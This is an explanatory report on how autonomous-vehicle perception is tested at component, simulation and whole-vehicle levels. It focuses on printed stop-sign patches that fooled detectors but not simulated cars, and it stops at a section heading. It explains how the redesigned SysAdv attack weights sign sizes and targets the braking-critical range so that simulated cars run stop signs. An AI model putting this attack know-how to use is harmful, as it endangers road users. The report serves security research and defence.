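# Testing the perception of autonomous vehicles for safety and security: components, simulation and whole vehicles

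## How perception is tested at three levels

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that does some or all of its own driving. Perception is the part of its driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as where other cars are, how the lane runs and whether there is a stop sign at the next junction. The usual sensors are cameras, radar and LiDAR. LiDAR sends out laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from their reflections.

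Engineers and security researchers test perception at three levels. They score a single software component, such as an object detector, on a set of images, let the driving software steer a virtual car through a simulated world, or test a complete car on a track or road. A result at one level may not hold at another. For example, a detector can miss a sign in dozens of images while the car using it still stops.

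How much a perception error matters also depends on who is driving. SAE International grades automation from level 0 to level 5. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and a human must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. From level 3 upward the system does the driving itself, though at levels 3 and 4 only in the conditions it was designed for. A level 3 system can still prompt a human to take over, but a level 4 vehicle needs no driver's seat.

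### From the camera to the brakes

If a car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles per hour (about 13 metres per second) and its camera records 20 images a second, the camera records one image every 67 centimetres, or about 60 over 40 metres. In a modular driving system, each image goes through a chain of separate programs.

The detector, which comes first, is a neural network that finds objects in an image. For each object, it outputs a box around the object, a label such as "stop sign" and a confidence score. A typical detector processes each image without using earlier ones.

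The tracker compares the new boxes with boxes from earlier images and opens a record, or track, for the sign once it has been detected often enough. It deletes the track only after the sign has been missing for a set number of images, so the rest of the system still receives the sign if the detector briefly misses it. Many systems also have a fusion stage, which reconciles the camera's objects with data from LiDAR or radar. A localization module estimates the car's position, and a prediction module forecasts where other road users will go.

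The planner uses these results to compute a path and a speed for the next few seconds. If the results include a stop sign, the planned speed falls to zero at the stop line. The controller converts the plan into commands that apply the brakes.

*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of attacks on perception by Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), describes a trust assumption throughout this chain, in which every module relies on the output of the one before it. If the detector misses a sign, the error can therefore pass through every later module, and the car does not brake. The error can also stop at the tracker if the detector had already found the sign from further away and its track is still active.

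Some designs replace the chain with an end-to-end system, in which one neural network goes from sensor data to a steering angle or a planned path. This removes convenient intermediate outputs for a tester to check. There may be no bounding box around a stop sign to score, so the tester compares the network's steering with a human driver's or checks whether the car stops. There may also be no separate tracker with a hand-set rule for how long to remember a sign.

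In a 2022 survey, *SoK*, Shen, Wang and colleagues wrote that industry overwhelmingly used the modular design because engineers can debug it, interpret it and write safety rules into it, and that end-to-end systems served only for demonstrations. That judgement is now dated. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) treats end-to-end networks as an established architecture and adds systems built on vision-language models, which handle images and text together. Research on how errors spread has been slower to move beyond the modular design. Another survey titled *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which covers 121 papers on sensor attacks, excluded end-to-end designs, so its findings about error propagation apply to the modular chain.

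### Recorded images, virtual roads, real cars

A component-level test scores one part of the driving system without the rest. For example, the tester runs a detector on real images from a public driving dataset, such as KITTI or nuScenes, and counts hits and misses. In security work, the usual score is the attack success rate, the share of frames or trials in which the component errs as the attacker intends. The test needs only a computer and a dataset, so a small research group can run it many thousands of times.

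A paper that reports a "physical" attack may still have tested only a component. If a researcher prints a pattern, films it from a car that a human drives and later runs a detector on the film, the test is at the component level. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) excluded such studies, even those presented as real-world evaluations, because no autonomous vehicle was involved and the researchers had only made their own dataset.

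In a simulation, the driving software can be a real system, such as Baidu's open-source Apollo, while a simulator such as CARLA or LGSVL supplies the road, the weather, the traffic, the sensor data and the physics of the car. This lets the tester measure system-level effects, meaning changes in what the vehicle does, such as a collision, a lane departure or a missed stop. The natural measure is the violation rate, the share of runs in which the vehicle breaks the rule under test. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues note that simulation is cheaper and faster than testing a real car, endangers nobody, lets the tester change the environment at will, and logs internal data that a real vehicle may not expose. Adapting a simulator to security work still takes a good deal of engineering, because somebody has to build the altered sign or false sensor signal into the virtual world.

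The weak point in simulation testing is the modelling. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways in which the reality gap, the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding physical one, can make test results misleading. If conditions are easier in the simulator than on the road, failures stay hidden and the tester gains false confidence, but if they are harder, the tester gets false alarms and engineers try to fix defects that exist only in the simulator.

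A whole-vehicle test relies least on modelling because the sensors, computer, tyres, brakes and road are all physical, although traffic on a closed track is staged. The tester can measure stopping distance and contact directly. Shen and colleagues put the cost of a suitable research vehicle at $250,000, not counting the test site and setup time, and most of the attacks in question aim to cause a crash. They rated real vehicles better than simulation for fidelity but worse for cost, safety, flexibility, speed and reproducibility. Even in some of the real-car experiments they surveyed, the driving system controlled only the steering.

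Mixed set-ups fall between pure simulation and testing on real roads, and engineers name them after the part that they put "in the loop" with a simulation. The table uses Lambertenghi and colleagues' definitions and includes the two pure cases for comparison.

| Test | Driving software | Computing hardware | Vehicle | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component-level | One part only | Any computer | None | Usually recorded images or sensor data |
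| Model-in-the-loop | A computational model of the driving logic | Any computer | Simulated | Simulated |
| Software-in-the-loop | The actual software | Any computer | Simulated | Simulated |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The actual software | Physical, such as a car's control unit | Usually simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The actual software | Physical | Physical | Partly or fully virtual |
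| Track or road | The actual software | Physical | Physical | Physical |

In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car might brake on an empty track for a pedestrian who exists only in its sensor feed. This tests the car's real brakes without endangering a pedestrian. Security researchers have begun to build platforms for such tests. *MetAdv* (2025) describes one built on CARLA that supports software-, hardware- and vehicle-in-the-loop tests and includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks.

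Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that these labels do not specify which parts of a test are simulated, and propose that researchers report six items separately: the scenario (road and weather), the other road users, perception, localization, actuation, and the control hardware and software. Two "vehicle-in-the-loop" studies can differ on most of these. In one, the car's camera films a real road with virtual traffic added, while in the other a computer replaces the camera's output, so only the first tests the camera. Small-scale model cars are also hard to classify because they have real sensors and motors, but success on one does not establish anything about a full-size car.

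### Open and closed loop

In an open-loop, or offline, test, the tester fixes the inputs in advance. *AD$^2$* (2026) describes the common form, in which an expert drives while a recorder stores the sensor data and the path. Later, the software under test receives the same data, and the tester compares its path with the expert's. The software's decisions do not affect the data it receives next, so if it steers towards the ditch, the next image still shows the road from the middle of the lane, where the human driver was.

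In a closed loop, the vehicle's actions change what its sensors receive next. Errors can grow because a small steering mistake gives the car a view from the wrong place, which leads to a larger mistake. Errors can also shrink, because a car that begins to slow for a sign collects more images per metre and has more chances to detect the sign again. An offline score measures neither effect, and Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which different inputs caused the same system to fail in offline and online tests.

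Open-loop testing differs from component-level testing, because a tester can also run a complete driving system on recordings. *AD$^2$* counts this as open-loop evaluation at system level. In this report, "system-level" on its own refers to the stricter case, in which the vehicle acts and the action has an effect.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) uses both kinds of test on one attack against cars that share LiDAR data. The attacker controls one car and falsifies its data to shift where another car, the victim, perceives a third vehicle. Replayed recordings showed that the attack corrupted the victim's predictions, but not how the victim would respond. The researchers therefore rebuilt the attack in CARLA, with perception, tracking, prediction and cruise control all running 20 times a second. When the false data made a car in the next lane appear to be in the victim's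 lane, the victim braked on a clear road. When the data made a stopped car appear to be out of the way, the victim failed to brake and hit it. In the worst case, the victim was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact. Because the cars in these driving tests were simulated, the results support a claim about the driving software but leave open how a physical vehicle would behave.

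### Safety and security

In this literature, safety concerns failures that happen without an attacker, while security concerns an adversary who searches for failures. A safety failure might occur because the sun is low behind a sign, snow covers it or a lorry blocks the view. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues make the same distinction, and classify studies of bad weather as functional testing rather than attacks.

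For safety, the right quantity is the average failure rate, which is the probability that the car fails in a situation drawn at random from *D*, the mix of situations it meets in ordinary driving. A tester can estimate this rate by driving the car over a long distance. If fatal crashes happen at a rate of *r* per kilometre, the chance of driving *n* kilometres without one is e^(−*rn*), which drops below 5% when *n* reaches about 3/*r*. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 150 million kilometres (a round number, for illustration). Then a car must cover about 450 million kilometres without a death before anyone can claim, with 95% confidence, that it does no worse. Lambertenghi and colleagues also refer to hundreds of millions of kilometres, and add that a software change can require fresh evidence. These requirements are a large part of the case for simulation.

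An attacker chooses how to change a scene instead of drawing one at random from *D*. Let *A* be the set of all changes an attacker can make, such as putting stickers on a sign or shining light at a sensor. Security depends on the failure rate under the worst change in *A*, whereas safety depends on an average failure rate. That average is almost no guide to the worst case, because the worst change may never occur by accident, even over all 450 million kilometres.

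A detector that misses one stop sign in 100,000 may be tolerable for safety, because the misses are scattered over many roads and most are harmless. But if an attacker finds a pattern that reliably causes a miss and puts it on one sign, every passing car with the same software will miss that sign, while the detector's average miss rate across the country barely changes.

A successful attack proves that the worst case is at least that bad, but a failed attack proves little because the next attacker may be better. Security researchers therefore want defences tested against adaptive attacks, whose designers know the defence and try to get around it. Shen and colleagues found that only three of the eight defence papers in their survey had run such tests.

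Weather matters in security tests too. An attacker's pattern on a sign has to work in rain, at dusk and from several distances, and Zhang and colleagues list weather, lighting, sensor noise and occlusion among the factors that weaken attacks outside the laboratory. A security test run only at noon on a dry day can therefore overstate the danger.

### What the attacker knows, and two meanings of "transfer"

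An adversarial input is a pattern, object or signal designed to make a perception system err. The idea began with digital images that researchers altered too slightly for people to notice. On the road, adversarial inputs also include printed stickers, oddly shaped objects, laser light and radio signals. A hiding attack stops the system from detecting a real object, and an appearing attack makes it detect an object that is not there.

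What such an attack shows depends on how much its designer was allowed to know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the neural network's weights, and can calculate which changes to an image will disturb the output most. A black-box attacker can at best observe the system's inputs and outputs. A grey-box attacker falls in between, typically lacking the weights but having the confidence scores or the sensor specifications. In the survey by Shen and colleagues, 66.7% of attacks were white-box, 24.1% grey-box and 9.3% black-box.

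Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues label the attacker's knowledge of the neural network separately from knowledge of the vehicle around it, a distinction that a single label per study would hide. In their sample, the typical attacker had white-box access to the network but only black-box knowledge of the vehicle. Khan and colleagues report that black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras, while attacks on LiDAR and radar mostly assume white-box access. White-box testing is a sensible way for a manufacturer to stress its own network, but it is weaker evidence of what an outsider could do to a production car, unless the network has leaked or the attacker owns a close copy.

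Many black-box attackers build their input against a close copy of the target model and hope that it also works on the target. When it does, researchers say that the attack transfers, and this report uses the term "model transfer". Researchers also use "transfer" for the step from a simulator to the physical world. For example, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues list the transferability of attacks from simulation to reality as a subject for future work. This report uses "carry over" for results that hold at another level of testing.

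Transfer between models and transfer from a detector to a whole vehicle do not imply each other. A pattern can fool ten different detectors and still never cause a car to miss a stop, because the tracker fills in the missed detections every time. Another pattern can cause one particular car to leave one particular road but have no effect on any other model. When a paper reports that an attack "transfers to the real world", readers have to check whether a printed pattern fooled a detector or made a vehicle do something wrong.

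### Which tests researchers have actually run

Shen and colleagues made the first systematic count. They searched the leading conferences in security, computer vision, machine learning and robotics for 2017 to 2021 and added a few well-known papers from elsewhere, for a total of 53 papers on attacks and defences. Some papers dealt with more than one component, so the tables have 63 entries. Of these, 90.5% included a component-level evaluation and 25.4% (16 of 63) included some form of system-level evaluation. Some included both, and 74.6% had only a component-level evaluation. For camera-based object detection, the most studied component, the system-level share was 7.4%.

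By contrast, surveys of neighbouring fields found that 100% of attacks on drones and 94% of attacks on speech recognition had a system-level evaluation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to car researchers, since a whole drone or speech recogniser is much cheaper to test than a whole car. Still, simulators were available, and most of the car studies had not used one.

Those numbers describe research up to 2021. Later surveys find the same imbalance, though they measure it differently. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues searched for papers from January 2017 to January 2024, retrieved 9,748 and kept 21 that met their criteria for a system-level attack. That ratio is weak evidence of the imbalance, because the search terms were very broad and a filter on publication venue removed most of the papers before anyone read them. The later screening is more informative. The team fully read 50 papers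 that looked relevant from their titles and abstracts, and excluded 29, many because they had evaluated the attack only on a dataset or reported no failure of the vehicle. Most of the remaining 21 had run their attacks in simulation.

Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 and found that most assessed attacks using datasets or simulators, and only a subset tested them physically. They accept cost, safety rules and equipment as legitimate reasons for not testing physically. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) is motivated mainly by the need for closed-loop tests on physical hardware. None of these works repeats the 2022 count with the same definitions, so there is no current figure to compare with the 25.4%.

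Research on the simulators themselves shows the same imbalance. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the reality gap. The metrics fall into four families: sensor and perception match, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies, about a quarter, reported metrics from more than one family. Studies that show simulated images to be lifelike have usually not shown that the car behaves the same way in simulation and in reality.

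The value of a system-level test also depends on how closely the tested system resembles a real driving stack. Zhang and colleagues observe that researchers often join a detector, a tracker and a predictor and treat the result as a driving stack, while real stacks switch between algorithms and smooth out noise in ways that change an attack's effect. Sensor fusion is the most obvious omission. A camera may still detect an object that an attacker has removed from the LiDAR data. Yet researchers had tested only four of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in their survey against a system that combines sensors.

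## Stop-sign patches that fooled detectors but not the simulated car

From 2018 onward, several research groups printed patterns that kept object detectors from finding a stop sign. They scored these hiding attacks by the share of video frames in which the detector missed the sign, without checking whether a car would then drive past it. Wang, Luo and colleagues ran that check on five combinations of attack and detector in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023). Their simulated car stopped at the sign in every run.

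*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites this result as evidence that an attack with a misdetection rate above 70% can leave a vehicle's behaviour unchanged. The published figures support a narrower claim, because most of that 70% comes from distances at which the detector also missed an ordinary sign. One of the original attacks also made the simulated car run the stop sign when the car braked more gently.

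### Real film, simulated car

The tests covered three attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and four detectors. YOLO v2, v3 and v5 are versions of a fast detector that finds and labels objects in one stage, while Faster R-CNN uses two stages and is slower. The team could not get source code from the creators of any of the attacks, so it rebuilt RP2 and FTE and printed SIB from images its creators shared. The rebuilt RP2 hid the sign in 61.0% of frames within 30 feet, compared with 63.5% in the original study.

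The team printed the signs at full size, stood them beside a real road and filmed them with an iPhone on sunny days, moving along the lane from 45 m away to 4 m. It split this approach into nine stretches, eight 5 m long and the nearest 1 m long, and ran the detectors on at least 400 frames from each to calculate a detection rate for each sign and detector at each distance.

The team then used those rates in the LGSVL simulator. The simulator supplies a perfect detection of its stop sign in every frame, and the team's code deleted detections at random, at the miss rate measured on the road for each stretch. The remaining detections went to a tracker, then to a lane-following planner from Baidu's Apollo, and then to controllers for speed and steering. The car approached at 25, 30 or 35 mph, the usual speeds on American roads with stop signs, and made ten runs at each speed from different starting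 positions. A run counted as a violation if the car went past the stop line.

This method doesn't rely on a simulator to render a printed pattern correctly, because a real camera has already filmed the real print. However, it closes the loop only partly, because a car can get more frames in each stretch by slowing down but can't change the detection rate for that stretch.

### A clean sign would have scored 66%

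| Attack and detector | Average attack success, 4–45 m | Same average for a clean sign | Violations at 25, 30 and 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 0% |
| SIB on YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 44.5% | 0% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 44.5% | 0% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| SIB on Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |

The attack figures are plain averages over the nine stretches and count every missed frame as a success. The clean-sign column is calculated the same way from the detection rates that Wang and colleagues published for an unaltered sign. YOLO v2 never detected the clean sign from more than 20 m away, so RP2 scored 99.9% or 100% on five of the nine stretches and would have scored almost the same there without its pattern.

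Nearer the sign, RP2 had very little effect at the distances where a driver would think about braking. Between 15 and 20 m, YOLO v2 detected the patterned sign in 34.6% of frames and the clean one in 31.3%. Between 10 and 15 m, the rates were 76.2% and 71.3%. If the pattern had any effect at these distances, it made the sign slightly easier to detect. It lowered the detection rate only within 10 m.

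FTE on YOLO v5 is a better example of an attack that worked on the component but failed on the car. It cut the detection rate from 89.4% to 48.4% between 25 and 30 m, and from 52.3% to 3.9% between 30 and 35 m. From 20 to 25 m, however, the detector still found the sign in 88.2% of frames, early enough for the car to stop. The zero for Faster R-CNN provides almost no information about vehicles, because the attack barely affected the detector. The team suspects that its copy of Faster R-CNN differed from the one SIB's designers used.

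### Braking distance and the tracker's memory

A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2, so it travels *v*²/(2*a*). From 30 mph (13.4 m/s), with a deceleration of 6.0 m/s², the stopping distance is 13.4²/12 = 15.0 m. Wang and colleagues take 6.0 m/s² as the vehicle's maximum deceleration and 3.4 m/s² as a safe one.

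The table adds the distance that the car covers while a tracker waits through missed frames, at 20 frames a second.

| Speed | Braking distance at 6.0 m/s² | Braking distance at 3.4 m/s² | Distance covered in 6 frames | Distance covered in 40 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10.4 m | 18.4 m | 3.4 m | 22.4 m |
| 30 mph | 15.0 m | 26.5 m | 4.0 m | 26.8 m |
| 35 mph | 20.4 m | 36.0 m | 4.7 m | 31.3 m |

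The tracker opens a track after *H* consecutive detections and deletes it after *R* consecutive misses. Wang and colleagues took three pairs of values: *H* = 4 and *R* = 6 from Apollo, 3 and 5 from the open-source driving system Autoware, and 4 and 40 from a research paper on tracking.

To make the car run the sign, an attack has to ensure that no track exists when the car reaches its braking distance. It can do so by keeping the detector from ever finding the sign *H* times in a row. SIB failed to do this against YOLO v3. A car doing 30 mph has to start a hard stop 15.0 m from the sign, and it records about seven frames between 20 and 15 m. The detector found the patterned sign in 90.4% of frames in that range, so if frames are independent, the probability that it found the sign in any given four in a row is 0.904⁴, or 67%. The chance of a track forming before the car has to brake is higher,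 because four detections in a row could start at several points in those seven frames, and the detector also found the sign in 38.2% of frames between 25 and 20 m.

Alternatively, the attack can let a track form and then hide the sign for long enough that the track is deleted. The sign then has to disappear at a distance of *v*²/2*a* plus the distance the car covers in *R* frames. At 30 mph with hard braking and *R* = 40, the sum is 41.8 m. None of the YOLO versions detected even a clean sign from beyond 40 m, so there would be no track to delete. With *R* = 6, the sum is only 19.0 m, and an attack that works at that range could get the track deleted.

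An earlier experiment by a team with some of the same members fits this arithmetic. Shen and colleagues rendered signs with RP2 and a third attack, ShapeShifter, in the simulator. They could not reproduce SIB, so they modelled it by dropping detections at the rates its designers had reported. The car drove at 10 to 30 mph, with *H* = 4, *R* = 40 and planned braking at 3.4 m/s². RP2 and SIB never caused a violation. ShapeShifter caused one in every run at 10 mph and in none at 15 mph or above. At 10 mph the car needs 2.9 m to brake and covers 8.9 m in 40 frames, so the detector has to lose the sign about 12 m away. ShapeShifter hid it in more than 90% of frames within 10 m, which is close to that distance. At 15 mph the detector has to lose the sign 20 m away.

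Driving slowly therefore gives the attack time to erase an existing track. But driving fast makes it easier to prevent a track from forming, because the car has to decide whether to stop while the sign is still small and hard to detect.

Detections inside the minimum braking distance can matter, depending on the tracker, although Wang and colleagues assume they hardly do because the car is by then either committed to stopping or too late to stop. In the planner that Shen and colleagues describe, a car that loses the track while braking speeds up again. A hard stop from 30 mph lasts 2.2 seconds. A tracker with *R* = 40 keeps the sign for 2 seconds after the last detection, but one with *R* = 6 keeps it for only 0.3 seconds, so an attack that works only at close range could still interrupt the stop. The original attacks were mostly weak at close range, which is probably why the issue did not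 affect Wang and colleagues' results.

### Most images of a sign are small

Wang and colleagues traced the failures to how earlier researchers had prepared their patterns. To make a pattern work at many distances, designers optimize it over a range of apparent sign sizes. Earlier designers had given every size in the range equal weight, although a moving car does not encounter them equally often.

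In a pinhole camera, similar triangles relate the apparent size *s* of a sign to its real size *L*, its distance *D* and the focal length *f*:

*s* = *fL*/*D*, and therefore *D* = *fL*/*s*.

If the car moves at constant speed *v* and the camera records *η* images a second, it records *η*/*v* images for every metre of road. The road that corresponds to a small change d*s* in apparent size is (*fL*/*s*²) d*s*. Multiplying the two gives the number of images per unit of apparent size:

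*ηfL*/(*vs*²).

Since *η*, *f*, *L* and *v* are constant during the approach, the density is proportional to 1/*s*².

Suppose the car approaches the sign from 40 m to 5 m at 25 mph, recording 20 images a second. It records about 36 images between 40 and 20 m, 18 between 20 and 10 m, and 9 between 10 and 5 m. The sign's size in the image doubles over each interval. If a designer samples sizes uniformly over the whole range, 57% of the samples come from the last interval, where the car can no longer stop, but only 14% of the images do. The first interval provides 14% of the samples and 57% of the images.

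The redesigned attack, SysAdv, weights sizes by 1/*s*² and confines the optimization to what the paper calls the system-critical range. This range begins at the minimum braking distance, inside which the car can no longer stop in time, and ends at the farthest point from which the detector can find a clean sign. Narrowing the range matters because one pattern cannot easily work at every size. In a purely simulated comparison, RP2 prepared for a wide range of sizes hid the sign in 98.6% of frames at 4 to 5 m but in none at 10 to 15 m. The version prepared for a narrower range hid it in 6.7% of frames at the shorter distance and 68.3% at the longer one.

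The next table compares the printed signs before and after the redesign. Each figure is the percentage of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

| Distance | YOLO v2, clean | YOLO v2, original RP2 | YOLO v2, redesigned | YOLO v5, clean | YOLO v5, original FTE | YOLO v5, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0 | 41.8 | 36.1 | 0 | 8.8 | 16.5 |
| 5–10 m | 0 | 10.0 | 65.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
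| 10–15 m | 28.7 | 23.8 | 88.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| 15–20 m | 68.7 | 65.4 | 100 | 0 | 0.3 | 47.2 |
| 20–25 m | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 1.3 | 11.8 | 93.4 |
| 25–30 m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10.6 | 51.6 | 99.7 |
| 30–35 m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 47.7 | 96.1 | 100 |
| 35–40 m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 74.7 | 100 | 100 |
| 40–45 m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

For RP2 on YOLO v2, attack success in the system-critical range rose from 33.1% to 84.6%, and violations at 25 mph rose from 0% to 100%. The overall average rose much less, from 71.2% to 87.8%. The two critical-range figures match the average over 5 to 20 m, although the minimum braking distance at 25 mph is 10.4 m. Without the 5 to 10 m stretch, the rise would be from 44.6% to 94.0%, so the improvement does not depend on where the boundary is set. The car ran the sign because the tracker had no record of it to retain. The detector now never found the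 sign beyond 15 m, and between 15 and 10 m it found it in only 12% of frames, which puts the chance of detecting it in any given four frames in a row at 0.02%.

The other redesigned attacks did better at higher speeds, as the braking distances would suggest. FTE on YOLO v3 caused violations in 40% of runs at 25 mph and 100% at 30 mph. On YOLO v5, it caused violations in 80% of runs at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. At 25 mph, the YOLO v5 version caused no violations because the detector still found the sign in more than 95% of frames between 10 and 15 m. A further adjustment raised the rate to only 10%. Over all the settings compared, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points. Correcting the size weighting alone added about 20 points, and correcting the range alone added about 28.

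### How far the zero holds

The paper's main explanation uses braking distances of 15 m at 30 mph and 20 m at 35 mph, which correspond to maximum braking. The team also tested FTE on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with both decelerations and all three trackers. At 6.0 m/s², the original attack caused no violations. At 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings, 50% with Autoware's and 40% with the 40-frame tracker. With ten runs each, the differences between trackers may be due to chance, but 11 violations in 30 runs contradict the paper's general statement that existing attacks cannot achieve any system-level effect. The redesigned attack still did much better, averaging about 98% over the same six settings, against 18% for the original.

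Gentler braking may also have caused some of those violations independently of the attack. At 35 mph and 3.4 m/s², the car needs 36.0 m to stop, but between 35 and 40 m YOLO v5 detected even a clean sign in only 25.3% of frames. At that rate, the chance of four detections in a row is 0.4%, so a car with this detector would usually start to brake late for a clean sign too. Wang and colleagues report no clean-sign runs at this setting for comparison. Taken literally, the braking formula would make nearly every run a violation. Since the car stopped in most of them, it presumably braked harder than the nominal rate when it detected the sign late.

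The main result's clean-sign figures are also puzzling. A hard stop from 35 mph takes 20.4 m, and YOLO v2 never detected the clean sign from beyond 20 m, yet the paper reports no clean-sign violations for it at that speed. When the team later compared original and redesigned attacks, it left out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph, saying it had kept only settings in which the car never ran a clean sign. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the earlier reports of no clean-sign violations. Among the zeros for the attacks, those that appear in both comparisons deserve the most confidence: RP2 at 25 mph, FTE on YOLO v3 at 25 and 30 mph, and FTE on YOLO v5 at all three speeds.

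Ten runs per setting also give only a rough estimate of the violation rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no violations in ten runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The exact 95% confidence interval extends to the *p* at which this chance falls to 2.5%, which is 1 − 0.025^(1/10), or 30.8%. So zero violations in one setting is compatible with a car that runs the sign almost one time in three. Pooling an attack's 30 runs at three speeds lowers the limit to 11.6%, but this assumes that speed makes no difference. The rise from 0 to 10 violations in ten runs for RP2 is still clear, because the interval for ten out of ten starts at 69.2%. The single violation in ten for FTE on YOLO v5 at 25 mph does not differ meaningfully from zero. More simulated runs would have narrowed these intervals with little extra effort, but they would all have used the same films, shot in sunshine with one phone.

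Deleting detections at random is a more serious weakness. The simulation decided independently for each frame, 20 times a second, whether to delete the detection. Consecutive frames of a sign look nearly the same, so a detector that misses one will often miss the next. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that once a car comes within a pattern's effective range, the detector suddenly loses the sign for a sustained stretch, with only occasional detections.

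The length of a run of misses affects the tracker more than the average miss rate does. If a detector misses half of all frames and the frames are independent, a run of misses lasts six frames or more with probability 0.5⁵, about 3%. If it misses the same share in runs that average 20 frames, the probability is 0.95⁵, about 77%. The 9.6% of frames that YOLO v3 missed between 15 and 20 m under SIB could be single frames scattered over every approach, which would not affect any tracker, or the detector could have missed the sign for the whole 5 m on roughly one approach in ten.

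Safety researchers could model intermittent detection before 2023. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a simulated car that switches between detecting and missing an object according to a two-state Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The tester separately sets the average share of time the object is missed and the average length of a gap. *PEM* (2023) illustrates the difference with two vehicles, one with flickering detections and short gaps, the other with steadier detections but longer gaps. In the safety case in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

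It is unclear which way independent deletion biased Wang and colleagues' result. Clustered misses make it easier for an attack to erase a track, but the tracker can also open a track more easily when detections cluster, because four hits in a row become more likely at the same average rate. Feeding the actual sequences from the original videos into the simulator would have avoided the problem.

The claim that published attacks do not affect the car also applies only to stop signs. The same paper reports tests of a T-shirt pattern designed to hide a pedestrian, which was added digitally to real footage. With the original pattern, collisions occurred in about 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. The rates ranged from 0% for YOLO v3 and v5 at 25 mph to 100% for YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph. The redesign raised the average to about 82%. The paper gives no collision rates for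 a pedestrian in a plain shirt, so it is unclear in how many runs the car would have braked too late even without the pattern.

### Attempts to repeat it

The detectors were already old when the paper appeared. Faster R-CNN dates from 2015, YOLO v2 from 2017, YOLO v3 from 2018 and YOLO v5 from 2020. No one appears to have published a repeat of the full comparison, with original and redesigned attacks on the same simulated car, for a detector released in 2025 or 2026. The project page for *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* describes the paper as forthcoming and the code as "coming soon", so anyone attempting a repeat may have to rebuild the set-up.

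Wu and colleagues, from a different group, have come closest to repeating this work. They needed a strong attack to test a defence, so they printed a SysAdv sign and drove a camera towards it from 20 m. Without the defence, their small YOLO v5 model was unaffected between 20 and 12 m. It then missed the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 m, in every frame between 8 and 4 m, and in 46% closer than that. The attack is supposed to work before braking begins, but a car at 30 mph has to start a hard stop at 15.0 m, where the detector still saw the sign in full. The later misses could matter in a car that speeds up again when its tracker drops the sign, but the outdoor test covered only the detector.

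They also ran a closed-loop test in CARLA. The simulated car began to stop once the detector had found the sign in three frames within a short window, two of them consecutive. Without an attack, it stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the pattern and no defence, missed stops became more common as speed rose. At 40 km/h (25 mph), the car missed more than half of its stops even when the researchers weakened the pattern by partly matching its brightness to the surroundings. A second team, using a different simulator and stopping rule, therefore found that a SysAdv pattern can make a simulated car run a stop sign. The team did not test the older attacks in the loop, so its findings neither support nor contradict the original result of zero for those attacks.

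The study's outdoor and simulator results are hard to reconcile. A car travelling at 40 km/h records about 14 frames between 20 and 12 m from the sign. If the printed sign's outdoor detection rates had applied in the simulator, the car would have had ample time to confirm the sign before the pattern took effect. The attack was apparently more effective at a distance in CARLA than on the road, which is the error Wang and colleagues had tried to avoid by measuring real prints first.

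In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test vehicle approached a printed ShapeShifter sign from 50 m, and the pattern fooled its detector at 25 and 20 m. Those distances matter for a car at 35 mph, although the result concerns detection, not braking. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) describes patterns against traffic-light detectors on an automated research car at distances of 1 to 7 m. Even with maximum braking, a car travelling faster than about 20 mph needs more than 7 m to stop. For appearing attacks with false stop signs, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) used the simulation platform built by Shen and colleagues, and attributes the gap between its own attack and older ones mainly to the distance from which each works.

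*Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues, 2025) reports an apparently opposite result, which shows how much the outcome depends on the set-up. In CARLA, the car stopped before a clean stop sign but about 10 m beyond an altered one. It was travelling at 85 km/h (53 mph), from which a hard stop takes about 46 m, and it applied constant braking once the detector's confidence passed a threshold. At that speed, a short delay in detection is enough to cause an overrun. The paper also describes no tracker, so the test has little bearing on a car with one travelling at 25 to 35 mph.

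Wang and colleagues listed commercial vehicles as the next thing to test. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that the software in production cars can keep a sign in memory after detecting it once, so an attack that hides the sign has to work for the car's entire approach.

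## Sign attacks tried on four production cars

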